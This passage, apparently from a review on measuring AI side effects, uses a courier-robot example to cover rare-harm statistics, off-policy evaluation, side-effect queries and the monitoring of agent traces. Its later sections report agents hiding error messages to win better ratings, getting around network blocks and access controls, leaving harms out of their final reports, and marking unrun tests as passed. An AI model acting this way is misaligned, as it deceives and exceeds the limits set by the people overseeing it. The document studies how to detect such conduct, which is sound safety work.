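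In return, the indirect guarantee covers every possible harm, but direct counting can also cover a long list. For 1,000 named harms, the manager replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(1,000/δ). If none of them occurs in about 4,000 runs, the manager can bound all 1,000 rates below 0.25% at once.

In practice, π̂ may be much more accurate than guaranteed, but it can still be wrong in the situations that matter for side effects. If no recording shows a shut door, simulating π̂ will only reproduce the estimation method's guess about what the policy does there, however many simulations are run.

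The indirect route can work better if the manager knows how the building works. Suppose the manager knows that the door is shut in 1 run in 200, that brushing past the vase breaks it half the time, and that the robot always does the same thing in the same state. The manager can then compute the exact breakage rate, 1/400, from a single recording of the detour. There is a 95% chance that 598 recordings include at least one detour, but a manager who only counted breakages in them would have a 22% chance of seeing none.

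There are three other situations in which π̂ is useful.

The first is a harm that nobody thought of until after the test. If the recordings show the harm, the manager can rescore them, or label some and retrain the classifier. The confidence limit still holds as long as nobody chose the new harm by looking at these runs. But sometimes the recordings lack the necessary details. Suppose a tenant complains that the robot holds up the lift on busy mornings, and all the recordings come from weekends. The manager can combine π̂ with a model of morning traffic to work out how long people would wait, provided the robot acts the same way when people are there.

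π̂ also helps when the building changes. Suppose a new door closer will keep the door shut in 1 run in 10. The old breakage count mixes the robot's behaviour with the door's, so it can't predict what will happen. With a π̂ that takes the detour, the manager can multiply 1/10 × 1 × 1/2 and get a new rate of 5%. This assumes that the robot keeps the same policy. If it plans afresh for the new building, the manager has to infer its reward first.

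Finally, comparing a policy with a baseline requires runs of the baseline, which the manager may not have. In *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, the researchers planned to study 1,250 patients who took the drug. If none had developed liver problems, the rule of three would have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases in such a group, so they added a similar number of patients who did not take the drug, and another comparison group of 10,000.

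The manager would need to do the same for the building with the draught. Measuring the difference in breakage rates between the courier and one that waits, to within 0.1 percentage points, would take about 19,000 runs of each. With π̂ and a good simulator, the manager could run both policies with the same doors and draughts, so that only the runs in which they act differently affect the result. But if the simulator leaves out the draught, the manager will attribute breakages to the robot that would have happened anyway.

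### Testing many policies in one building

Software updates create the opposite problem because they change the policy while the building stays the same. Lu and Yi point out that runs validating one policy do not directly certify another, so the manager would need 1,200 new clean runs after every update.

Their alternative is to estimate how the environment works once and reuse the result for every policy. They also replace the average penalty with the probability that a run's total damage exceeds a budget. This matters because a robot that does 1 point of damage in every run has the same average as one that does 100 points in 1 run out of 100.

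For a known policy, Lu and Yi build a table of values q(s, b, h), the probability that the robot will exceed its budget if it is in state s at step h with b points left. If it takes action a, at a cost of c points, then

q(s, b, h) = Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) × q(s′, b − c, h + 1)

At the last step, q is 1 if the budget has run out and 0 otherwise, so a program can compute q by working backwards from there to the start. The actual method also discounts later damage and rounds costs up as a precaution.

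Since the tester doesn't know T exactly, the program collects samples of what happens after each action in each state. It then works out which transition probabilities are consistent with the samples, and at each step uses the ones that make q largest. The result is at least as high as the true probability, unless the samples are unusually misleading. This holds for all policies at once, including one the tester picks after seeing the data.

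The method requires a tester who can try every action in every state. The courier robot has 500 state-action pairs, and its manager has recordings of only the 100 that the robot chooses. The tester must also know the policy, so a manager who used π̂ instead would have to account for its error as well.

### Evaluating a policy from another policy's runs

Off-policy evaluation estimates the average score of one policy from recordings of another. It is useful if the maker offers an update and the manager wants to check it before letting it into the building. The simplest method gives each recorded run τ the weight

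w(τ) = ∏ₜ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

and averages the weighted scores. Both policies face the same environment, so the environment's factors in the probability of a run cancel out.

Suppose that when the door is shut, the old software takes the detour in a tenth of the runs and waits in the rest. The new software always takes the detour. A recorded detour has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10, a run where the robot waits at the shut door has a weight of 0, and all other runs have a weight of 1. The old software breaks the vase in 1 run in 4,000. Multiplying this by 10 gives 1/400, the correct rate for the new software. But because each breakage counts ten times, the estimate varies more, and it takes about ten times as many recordings to reach the accuracy of direct counting.

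The weights can become extreme in long runs. If, at each of 50 steps, the new software always takes an action that the old one takes with probability 0.9, only 0.5% of the old runs match the new policy. Each of those has a weight of 194, and the rest have a weight of 0.

The method also needs coverage, meaning the old policy must sometimes do whatever the new one might do. If the old software always waits at a shut door, no recording includes the detour, and the estimated breakage rate is 0 however many recordings there are. The manager can detect missing coverage from the weights, which average 1 when coverage is complete. Here they would average 0.995, so 0.5% of the new policy's runs have no counterpart in the recordings, and the vase might break in all of those runs.

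Brown and colleagues add that off-policy evaluation often needs a lot of data, gives highly variable estimates, and typically requires explicit access to both policies. If the old policy's probabilities are unknown, the manager can estimate them from the recordings, as *Importance Sampling with an Estimated Behavior Policy* does.

### Starting the robot at the shut door

If the manager shuts the door and starts the robot in front of it, the vase breaks in half the trials. The chance that the vase survives ten trials is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so ten trials have a 99.9% chance of revealing the breakage. The manager would need about 2,770 ordinary runs to have the same chance.

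Clean trials with the door shut are also more informative than clean ordinary runs. If the vase survived all ten trials, the upper limit on its breakage rate with the door shut would be 26%. Since the door is shut in 1 run in 200, the detour would break the vase in at most 0.13% of ordinary runs. Reaching the same limit with ordinary runs alone would take about 2,300 clean ones. But the ten trials cover only the shut door, and the manager must know how often it is shut to calculate the limit for ordinary runs.

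*A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling* (Weng, Capito and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two aims of such tests. Falsification is the search for a failure and concentrates on dangerous situations. Validation usually means estimating the failure rate and must cover the whole range of situations the system will operate in.

Importance sampling combines the two by making dangerous situations more common in the test and correcting for this afterwards. The manager could shut the door in half the test runs. Each run with a shut door would have a weight of (1/200)/(1/2) = 0.01, and each run with an open door a weight of 1.99. In 100 test runs, the vase would break about 25 times. The weighted average would be 25 × 0.01/100 = 0.0025, which is the correct rate. This estimate is about as accurate as a count from 13,300 ordinary runs.

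Weng and colleagues warn that such a test must still include some obviously safe cases. If the manager tested only shut doors, the estimate would leave out any harm the robot does when the door is open. A breakage with the door open would also change the estimate a lot, because it is weighted 199 times as heavily as a breakage on the detour.

They also object that a failure rate doesn't show which situations lead to failure. They propose to look for the set of situations from which the system stays safe. For the courier, this set would include starting with the door open but not with it shut. To check a proposed set, the tester starts runs from random points in it and requires N runs without a failure, where

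N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

Here ε is the share of the set that may still be unsafe and β is the accepted chance of error. With ε = 0.0025 and β = 0.05, N is 1,197, the same as the exact form of the rule of three gives. With this kind of result, a manager could let the robot work only while the door is open.

### A driving test for values

The "driver's test" in *Value Alignment Verification* checks whether a robot acts on a person's values. Brown and colleagues call a policy π′ ε-aligned if, from every state s,

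V*(s) − V^π′(s) ≤ ε

where V* is the most that any policy could achieve by the person's own reward and V^π′ is what the robot's policy achieves. This is stricter than a limit on the average, because it also covers states that the robot hardly ever reaches. It also covers more than side effects, so a robot that does no damage but takes too long would fail.

Most of their exact results assume that the robot is rational, meaning that its actions are optimal for some reward, and that its reward and the person's are weighted sums of the same features. The tester can then check the robot's weights against half-space constraints like the one for the vase.

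Suppose the manager would take 50 points off for a broken vase. The robot doesn't need the same penalty to pass. By the earlier calculation, it steers around the vase whenever its own penalty is more than 4 points. At exactly 4, the robot would be indifferent and might break the vase or avoid it, which is why Brown and colleagues use strict inequalities. Without them, a robot that gave every outcome a reward of 0 would also pass, because any action would be optimal for it.

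The number of questions depends on what the tester can ask. In the table, k is the number of features and d is the largest number of states one action can lead to. The last column assumes k = 3 for the courier (deliveries, steps and broken vases) and d = 2.

| What the tester asks for | Questions needed for an exact test | Courier |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's weights | 1 | 1 |
| The reward for a state | At most k | 3 |
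| The values of states and actions | At most k(d + 1) | 9 |
| Its preference between two runs | Grows only logarithmically | Depends on the runs |
| Its action in a state | No finite number is enough | None |

The last row applies when the tester can only observe actions and the robot may choose them at random. A robot that picks one of five actions at random, only one of which is right, answers n questions correctly with probability (1/5)ⁿ, which is tiny for large n but never 0. If the tester could see the action probabilities, checking each state once would be enough.

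Brown and colleagues therefore tried three rules for choosing a limited number of states in which to ask a robot for its action, using randomly generated grids and robots with the wrong rewards. By design, an aligned robot would pass under any of the rules, but a misaligned one could pass too. Asking about critical states produced many redundant questions, and their number grew with the size of the grid even when the reward stayed equally simple. Asking about states along runs chosen by SCOT, the machine-teaching program, almost always gave accurate results. The rule based on the half-space constraints required fewer questions but passed more misaligned robots than SCOT did.

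In a simulated driving task, a program built a test for other drivers without the tester having to write down a reward. The program had a simulated person choose between pairs of runs, then kept the most useful comparisons as the test. The best tests classified every driver correctly, and one of them used only 6 of the 100 comparisons collected.

Accuracy was at most 72% in a pilot study with real preferences, supplied by the researchers themselves. They counted a driver as aligned if one of its best runs looked reasonable to them. They call this procedure unjustified, because a driver that looks fine in one run may still behave badly in states it seldom reaches. A few ordinary runs are a poor test of the courier for the same reason.

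A tester who can build environments needs only two. The tester first rescales the rewards so that the worst state has a reward of 0 and the best a reward of 1. In every other state, the robot can stay or gamble, and gambling leads to the best state with probability α and otherwise to the worst. Suppose the state with a broken vase has a reward of 0.3, and the tester tolerates an error of 0.05. In that state, α is 0.25 in one environment and 0.35 in the other, so the robot should stay in the first and gamble in the second.

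A robot that chooses correctly in every state of both environments must have rewards within 0.05 of the tester's when measured on the same scale. Brown and colleagues prove that the robot is then ε-aligned in every environment with the same states and rewards, whatever effects actions have. If rewards count for 10% less at each later step, ε is 1 point out of a possible 10. But each of the two questions requires a complete policy, so a robot with 100 states would have to give almost 200 answers.

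Brown and colleagues regard the shared features as their biggest assumption. This assumption is serious for side effects because many of them occur when the robot's model leaves something out. For example, a robot with no concept of a vase can't state its reward for a broken vase.

### Asking people which effects they mind

All these tests require someone to decide which changes count as harm. If the policy is fixed, the manager can list the changes it makes in the recorded runs and ask people whether each is acceptable. If the agent is still planning, the list depends on the answers, because the agent may choose a different route each time someone rejects a change.

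Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, have the agent sort the features of its surroundings into three groups: free features, which it may change; locked features, which it must not change; and features it is unsure about. It treats each feature in the third group as locked until a person says otherwise.

In their main example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest path crosses a clean carpet. The other ways in require it to open an inner door, and on some of them it also has to move a box. The robot works out what to ask about as follows:

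1. It plans as if it could change anything, and finds that it would dirty the carpet.
2. It plans again with the carpet locked, and finds that it would move the first box and open the inner door.
3. It repeats this with different combinations of these features locked, and adds anything new that it would change.
4. It stops when no combination adds a feature.

The resulting list has four relevant features: the carpet, two of the boxes and the inner door. The robot never asks about a third box or an outer door, because its best plan would leave them alone whatever the answers were. It also skips 11 of the 16 possible combinations, because earlier plans already cover them.

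If the robot can ask about only a few features, it chooses the question with the smallest maximum regret. A question's maximum regret is the most value, over all possible answers, that the robot's plan could lose compared with the plan it could have followed after asking a different question. Zhang and colleagues tested this method on 1,500 random layouts with ten carpets each. The program always found a question as good as the best one from an exhaustive search. Its advantage over a simpler, greedy method was largest when it could ask about four of ten relevant carpets.

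This approach can also distinguish lasting changes from temporary ones. In one variation, the robot could ask whether it was allowed to leave a door open or had to close it again. It asked about the carpet instead, because closing the door takes one extra step while avoiding the carpet takes a longer detour.

The 2018 method starts from a plan that the robot already knows to be safe. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), by the same three researchers, drops this requirement. The robot asks one question at a time until it has found a safe plan or proved that there isn't one, and it tries to ask as few questions as possible on average.

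Suppose there are two routes to the switch. Both cross carpet A, then one crosses carpet B and the other carpet C. The robot thinks A is free with probability 0.5, and B and C with probability 0.6 each. Starting with A takes 1.7 questions on average, compared with 2.24 for starting with B or C, even though B and C are more likely to get a "yes". This is because a "no" about A rules out both routes.

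The best order changes if the probabilities are 0.9 for A and 0.1 each for B and C. A safe route is now unlikely, and asking about B and then C is the quickest way to prove that there is none. This order takes 2.09 questions on average, compared with 2.71 if the robot starts with A. In simulations with up to 14 carpets, two quick rules for choosing questions came close to the best possible average. With 14 carpets, computing the exact best question took about 41 seconds each time.

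Both methods assume that people understand the features the robot asks about, and that the answer for one feature gives no information about another. The robot's model must also include everything its actions might change. The courier's model has no vase, so the courier would never ask whether it may break one.

### Reviewing behaviour before it happens

People can also judge simulated runs, which lets them object before the agent does any damage. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) describes a method called ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation). It begins with a model of how the environment responds to actions, which a program can learn from random movements or safe demonstrations. ReQueST uses this model to simulate runs, has a person give each step a reward, and trains neural networks to predict those rewards.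 The agent starts work only when the person is satisfied with the predictions.

The program invents four kinds of run, each for a different purpose:

- runs on which the trained networks disagree most, because the person's answers will be most informative there
- runs with the highest predicted reward, to catch behaviour that the networks wrongly rate as good
- runs with the lowest predicted reward, to learn what is unsafe
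- runs that differ most from earlier ones, to cover more situations

Leike and Reddy tested this with simulated users. In one task, an agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It started in one corner during training and in the opposite corner, near the trap, during the test. Methods that learned only from the agent's own training runs never learned about the trap, because those runs didn't go near it. ReQueST generated hypothetical runs that included the trap, and with enough questions its agent stopped crashing altogether. In a car-racing game, ReQueST's reward peaked at about 1,700 points, while the other methods stayed below 1,000.

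A manager could use the same approach to show tenants a simulated courier brushing past a vase, leaving a door open or blocking a corridor. The tenants' answers would help define the side-effect score. They would not measure how often the courier does these things, because the program generates runs to be informative, not to reproduce the courier's policy. To measure that, the manager would still have to apply the score to real runs or to simulated runs of π̂.

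The quality of the review also depends on the model of the environment. Leike and Reddy acknowledge that such a model can be hard to obtain in complex visual settings, and they had tried ReQueST only in simulations with fairly simple dynamics. If the program learned its model from runs in which nothing ever touched a vase, the invented runs might show the vase staying upright as the robot brushes past, and the tenants would see nothing to object to.

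## When the record of a run leaves out the harm

The tests in the previous section assume that an observer can see any harm in a run. Suppose the only camera in the building is on the front of the courier robot. The vase falls behind the robot, so the recording shows neither the fall nor the pieces. The manager would count no breakages, no matter how many detours they watched.

### Runs and records

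The observer receives only a record of the trajectory τ, written o = O(τ), where the function O keeps some states and actions and drops the rest. The same applies to agents built on language models. *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents* (2026) treats logging as a separate component of the software around the model, one that turns the full history into a record people can audit.

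The probability of a record is the total probability of all the runs that produce it:

P(o | π) = Σ P(τ | π), over all τ with O(τ) = o

Suppose one courier brushes past the vase with its parcel tray out, and another pulls the tray in first and never touches the vase. The camera doesn't show the tray, so a run that breaks the vase leaves the same record as a run that doesn't, and each possible record has the same probability for both couriers. The probability of N independent records is the product of their individual probabilities, so it is also the same for both couriers.

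Any method of judging the records must therefore reach each verdict as often for one courier as for the other. If their breakage rates are c₁ and c₂, any estimate of the breakage rate will be off by at least |c₁ − c₂|/2 on average for at least one of them. With rates of 1/400 and 0, that error is at least 0.125 percentage points, whether the manager has a hundred records or a million. The shut door is a different problem, because enough recordings would eventually include it.

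A small improvement in the record can make the difference detectable. If a microphone picks up one crash in ten, a crash appears in 1 in 4,000 of the first courier's records and in none of the second's. The manager can then tell the couriers apart, but needs about ten times as many runs as with a full view of the vase.

### A log with a missing error

*When Your AIs Deceive You* works through the failed installation from the introduction. An agent first installs some drivers, which is worth 1 point. It can then stop or try to install a second program, which adds 10 points if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failure leaves nothing in the log. Suppose a hidden failure subtracts 6 points, because the observer dislikes it slightly more than a visible one.

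A run that stops after the drivers is worth 1 point, a run with a visible failure −4, and a run with a hidden failure −5. The first and last leave the same log. An observer who thinks they are equally likely rates that log at (1 − 5)/2 = −2, so the hidden failure, the worst of the three runs, gets a better rating than the visible failure at −4. The visible failure gets the better rating only if the observer is more than 5/6 (83%) sure that a missing message means a hidden failure.

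Many developers train language models on such judgements, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the states fully determine the record, this training favours the policy with the highest average rating, which may not be the one with the highest true value. The table compares three policies in two cases. In the first, the installation works half the time and the observer assigns a 50% probability to a hidden failure. In the second, it works 10% of the time and the observer assigns a hidden failure 90% probability.

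| After installing the drivers | True value (50% success) | Rating (50% suspicion) | True value (10% success) | Rating (90% suspicion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try, and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try, and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the agent should show its errors but gets a higher rating for hiding them. The paper's term for this is deceptive inflation. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if its average rating is higher and the observer overestimates its runs by more on average.

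In the second case the agent should stop, but the observer is so suspicious that stopping looks like a hidden failure. The observer gives its highest rating to an attempt that will probably fail and leave a clear error in the log. This is overjustification: the observer underestimates the agent's policy less than the reference policy, but the agent's policy has a lower true value. The paper compares it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting accounting for last week's work and has no time left to plan the next steps.

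The main theorem applies when the states determine the record and the best policy has a higher true value but a lower rating than the highest-rated policy. The highest-rated policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the best one.

A building manager who buys whichever of several couriers has the cleanest recordings also favours couriers that break things off camera, even if no designer intended this. An observer who knew the exact policy and environment and reasoned perfectly would give ratings that were right on average, but could also work out the policy's value without any records.

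### Using what the observer believes

Ordinary training treats a rating as a judgement of the run that took place, although it is a judgement of the runs the observer had in mind. A learning program that knew the observer's beliefs could correct for this. If B(τ | o) is the probability the observer gives to run τ after seeing record o, and G(τ) is how much the observer values that run, then

rating of o = Σ B(τ | o) G(τ)

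Each record gives one equation for the unknown values G. When the observer only says which of two records is better, the equations can determine G only up to an added constant, which doesn't affect the ranking of policies. Apart from that constant, the ratings determine G if and only if every change to G that a reward for individual states could produce would alter some rating.

The installation example fails this condition. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the ratings determine only the average value of those two runs. If the observer thinks the two runs are equally likely, values of 11 and 11 fit the ratings, but so do 1 and 21. A program that assigned 21 to the run with suppressed errors would teach the agent to suppress them.

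In the paper's other example, an agent installs Python and then an add-on that shows no message when it installs successfully. Two runs again produce the same log, but other logs determine the value of one run, so the rating of the shared log gives the value of the other. In simulations of four cases, two from each example, training that took beliefs into account led to the best policy in three, while ordinary training never did. One of the three successes was luck, according to the paper, because the ratings had not determined the values.

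People rarely assign probabilities to complete runs. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs using features, such as whether a piece of code is simple or contains a security flaw. The observer's rating is a weighted sum of the features that seem present. The program can recover the weights that matter if it can build the true feature list of every possible run by adding and subtracting multiples of the lists the observer had in mind.

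In one example, an evaluator rates four pieces of code and overlooks a security flaw in one of them. None of the ratings then depends on how the evaluator feels about security flaws, so a program could infer that they are desirable. Adding a fifth piece of code, in which the evaluator does notice a flaw, solves the problem, provided the program takes into account that the evaluator overlooked the first one. The evaluator believes the fifth piece differs from the misjudged piece only in having a flaw, so the difference between their ratings is the value the evaluator places on a flaw.

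It is hard to know someone's beliefs exactly, but Lang and Forré prove that a more flexible model is enough, as long as it can reproduce both the observer's true values and their ratings and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from large neural networks but have not tried it. The 2024 paper also proves that, when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

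Both papers recover what the observer wants, not what happened in a given run. To use the recovered values, the program needs a full record of the run. A manager with only the forward-facing camera could learn exactly how much the tenants mind a broken vase and still not know how many vases broke.

### Harm in the runs of language-model agents

Language model agents usually leave a trace, a text record of each command and reply. The trace can contain far more than a camera shows, but it is long, and many users read only the agent's final report.

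In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm such reports leave out. They gave agents ordinary tasks, such as summarising a file or fetching data from a web page, without attacking the agents or trying to trick them. The test software simulated everyday errors, including missing files, missing pages and refused permissions. The sample was 2,000 runs with such errors, using nine models from four companies in five agent systems.

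A language model, GPT-5.4 mini, read the traces and sorted unsafe behaviour into 13 kinds. It found at least one behaviour of medium or high severity in 1,297 runs, or 65%. Agents searched through unrelated files, emailed strangers and got around access controls. These runs had simulated errors, so the rate doesn't show how often agents do harm in normal use. In 406 successful runs without simulated errors, the model flagged only one behaviour of medium severity and none of high severity.

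In their final reports, the agents mentioned only 51% of the medium- and high-severity behaviours. Some of the omitted behaviours were only plans or failed attempts, but the agents also left out 41% of the behaviours they had carried out. In one run, an agent got around a network block and saved instructions for doing so in a memory file that later agents would read. It reported the workaround but not the file. Disclosure also varied between systems running the same model, GPT-5, from 54% in Magentic-One to 86% in Codex. Someone who counted the harms in final reports could therefore rank the systems wrongly.

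Experts checked the judge on 260 behaviours and agreed with it on the kind of behaviour in 96.5% of cases and on the severity in 89.2%. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reviewed 150 of the flagged runs and agreed that 82% of them contained unsafe behaviour. If Gemini was right wherever it disagreed with the judge, the rate would fall from 65% to about 53%.

Traces from real use are plentiful, but they don't necessarily show how often a behaviour occurs. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang et al., 2026) searched 252,557 sessions of deployed agents for behaviours such as claiming that tests had passed without running them. A program scans each trace for signs of the behaviour, and a small language model then checks the matches. Both human annotators confirmed the behaviour in 84 of 100 sampled cases. The system finds examples of faults that someone already suspects, but only if they leave a visible signal,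 and by default it stops after collecting 50 examples of each.

### When the judge is wrong

*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) audited programs that label traces automatically. Eight models solved arithmetic problems with a calculator that gave a wrong answer 15% of the time, in up to 1,000 runs per model. The researchers kept the true and false results, so they knew what each agent should have noticed. The labels concerned checking and the spread of errors, not side effects, but the same problems arise for any label.

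One program was supposed to detect whether an agent had checked the calculator. It agreed with a human reviewer on 67 of 81 runs (83%), but it overcounted checks. The reviewer found real checks in only 6 runs (7%), while the program flagged 16 (20%), of which 4 were correct. Most of its false alarms came from counting any repeated calculation as a check, even when the agent was stuck in a loop.

The reviewer had picked the runs by hand and could see the program's labels, so two other people labelled 40 random runs without seeing those labels. They agreed only slightly more often than chance, with a kappa of 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So part of the trouble was that people did not share a clear idea of what counts as a check. A vague definition of a side effect could lead to the same disagreement.

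The program could also miss a recovery it had no rule for. Agents often replaced a wrong result with another value without repeating the calculation or commenting on it. Depending on the model, they did this in 10% to 85% of the cases where the researchers could tell what happened to the wrong result.

Suppose a judge flags a share s of harmful runs and a share f of harmless ones. If the true rate of harm is p, the share of runs flagged is

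p × s + (1 − p) × f

The table applies this to the courier, whose true breakage rate is 0.25%.

| Breakages flagged (s) | Harmless runs flagged (f) | Reported rate | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.25% | 100% |
| 80% | 0 | 0.20% | 100% |
| 80% | 0.25% | 0.45% | 45% |
| 80% | 1% | 1.20% | 17% |

Misses reduce the reported rate in proportion, while false alarms add almost the same amount whether harm is common or rare. Jha and colleagues found one false alarm in 406 runs, a rate of about 0.25%. That is small beside a rate of 65%, but it is as large as the courier's entire breakage rate. One false alarm in 406 runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%.

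In principle, the manager can correct for the errors by solving for p:

p = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

In the last row of the table, this gives the correct rate of 0.25%. But if the manager believed f was 0.8% instead of 1%, the answer would be 0.5%, and if the manager believed it was 1.2%, the answer would be about zero. To estimate f with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, the manager would have to check the judge's verdicts on roughly 10,000 harmless runs.

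It is easier to have a person review every flag. In 10,000 runs, the judge in the last row would flag about 120, of which 20 would be real breakages. Reviewing them removes the false alarms and leaves an estimate of 0.20%. The other 5 breakages are among the 9,880 unflagged runs, where a reviewer checking at random would find about one in every 2,000 runs. It takes less work to measure the misses by breaking a vase on purpose in some runs and counting how many of those the judge flags, much as Adeniji and colleagues planted wrong results. The planted breakages must be as hard to spot as real ones, or the test will overstate the share of breakages the judge catches.

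Misses also weaken a clean result. If the record shows 60% of breakages and the judge notices 80% of those, then s is 0.48. With no misses, 1,200 clean runs would put the breakage rate below 0.25% with 95% confidence. That limit has to be divided by s, so the same runs now put the rate only below 0.52%. If the record never shows a breakage, s is 0 and no number of clean runs gives a limit.

### Changes that the agent's software does not see

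A trace can include every command and reply and still leave out some of the commands' effects. In many companies, changing one database entry triggers automatic rules that change others, while the reply shows only that the update succeeded. *World of Workflows* (2026) tests agents in a simulated company of this kind.

*Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that assigns a piece of equipment to an employee called Alice. A hidden rule changes the equipment's priority, so transferring it later breaks company policy. The trace shows two successful commands and no sign of a problem.

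Gao and colleagues ran four models on 20 test tasks from *World of Workflows*. A run counted as safe only if every action complied with policy given the true state of the database, which the agent could not fully see. Agents with no extra software acted safely in 55% to 75% of tasks and completed 20% to 35% of tasks safely. Gao and colleagues then added a program that enforces known policies, infers possible hidden rules from past runs, and tests each one in a fresh copy of the environment. With this program, the agents completed 65% to 80% of tasks safely.

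The learned rules account for much of this gain. Deleting them from the finished system cut one model's safe completions from 15 of the 20 tasks to 8. Of the 54 rules learned across the four models, 49 were fully correct and 5 left out some of the conditions for applying them. These figures measure safe completion and don't show how often a change went unnoticed.

In another test, models saw 50 sequences of actions and had to name exactly those that broke a policy. Knowing the hidden rules also raised their accuracy here, by 10 to 22 percentage points. An observer with a good model of the environment can therefore infer some of what a trace leaves out. The observer also needs the earlier steps, since *LatentRiskBench* (2026) shows that the same final action can be safe or unsafe depending on what came before it.

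Information can also disappear between a tool and the model that called it. *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems* (2026) traced 51 effects of software flaws and found that 19 never reached the model in recognisable form.

### Recording the surroundings as well

An observer can compare the environment before and after the run instead of relying on the agent's software. *Agent-Diff* (2026) does this for agents that work with business software. It lists every database entry that the run added, deleted or changed, and fails the run if the list contains anything the task did not call for. *ComplexMCP* (2026) similarly counts the settings that should have stayed the same but didn't. In the courier's building, photographs of the corridor taken before and after each run would reveal a broken vase even if the robot had no camera.

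This comparison misses harm that leaves no difference at the end. An agent may switch off a safeguard and switch it back on, or read a private file without changing it. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) instead counts every unauthorised change in the trace, including in runs that complete the task. It can therefore catch a change that the agent later reverses, but not one that the trace leaves out.

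After each action, *World of Workflows* can list every update to the database, including those made by hidden rules. The observer can therefore see changes that the agent later undid and changes that no reply mentioned. Reading a private file leaves no entry in this list, so the observer also needs a log of what the agent opened and sent.

Any such record covers only the places someone chose to monitor. *Planarian* (2026) points out that agents change remote systems as well as the machine they run on, so a copy of the local disk is not enough. In a run discussed in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an agent renamed its own administrator account, and restoring the agent's saved state would have left the new name in place. A before-and-after comparison also doesn't show what caused a change, so the manager needs a baseline to separate the robot's breakages from those caused by a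 draught.

The record should include the evidence for each entry. In a second run from *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the agents recorded a check as passed although the trace contained no completed test. An observer who had only the summary would have counted that check as done. The agent also should not control the monitoring, because in the installation example it decided whether an error reached the log.

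## When sampled runs differ from later behaviour

Even a complete record covers only past runs. A building manager who approves the courier robot based on last month's recordings assumes that the same policy will run next month in similar situations. Later behaviour may differ from the recordings because the situations change, the robot makes so many more runs that very rare behaviour turns up, the maker replaces the software, or an agent acts differently when it believes that someone is testing it.

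### Changed situations

The new door closer is a change of this kind. The robot does the same thing in every state as before, but the door is now shut in 1 run in 10 instead of 1 in 200, which raises the courier's breakage rate from 0.25% to 5%.

The change also makes an estimated policy less accurate. Suppose the manager's π̂ waits at the shut door when the real robot takes the detour. This mistake used to affect very few runs, but it matters more as the door is shut more often:

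| Door shut in | Vases broken per 1,000 runs | Runs that π̂ predicts correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 200 | 2.5 | 99.5% |
| 1 run in 50 | 10 | 98% |
| 1 run in 10 | 50 | 90% |
| 1 run in 2 | 250 | 50% |

If the manager knows how much the situations have changed, old recordings still give an upper limit on the new breakage rate. When the door is shut in 1 run in 10 instead of 1 in 200, runs with a shut door become 20 times as likely and all other runs become slightly less likely, so the breakage rate can be at most 20 times as high. If 1,200 clean runs put the old rate below 0.25%, they put the new rate below 5%. To keep the limit at 0.25% after the change, the manager would have needed about 24,000 clean runs.

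This argument fails for a situation that could not arise before. If the tenants put a glass cabinet in the lobby, the old recordings give no upper bound on the damage, however many there are, because a run past the cabinet had zero probability when they were made.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a language model trained for long tasks that failed in new ways when some of the company's staff used it. Existing tests had not captured these failures. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and began to monitor whole trajectories before it restored limited access. OpenAI notes that a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing harm at each step, it does harm in 0.5% of runs of 50 steps but in 39% of runs of 5,000 steps.

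### Rare behaviour at a large scale

Suppose the maker sells a thousand couriers, which together make 100,000 runs a day. If a courier knocks over a fish tank in 1 run in 50,000, a test of 1,200 runs has a 2.4% chance of revealing the problem, but the fleet will knock over two tanks a day on average. By the rule of three, the maker would need about 150,000 runs with no tank knocked over to show that the rate is probably below 1 in 50,000.

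Language models answer billions of queries a day, so their developers have the same problem on a larger scale. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that a test is too small to show. They use the elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's answer to a given query shows the unwanted behaviour. A model may refuse a dangerous request a thousand times and still have a small chance of answering it, so two queries that never produced a bad answer can have different probabilities of producing one.

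The method works as follows:

1. The tester collects some queries, such as 1,000, from the same source as the queries the model will receive in use.
2. For each query, the tester measures the elicitation probability p, either by sampling many answers or by reading off the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful answer.
3. The tester converts each p into a score, −log(−log p), and keeps the ten highest scores.
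4. The tester fits a straight line that relates these scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
5. The tester extends the line to rarer queries, such as the worst 1 in 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of distribution, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution.

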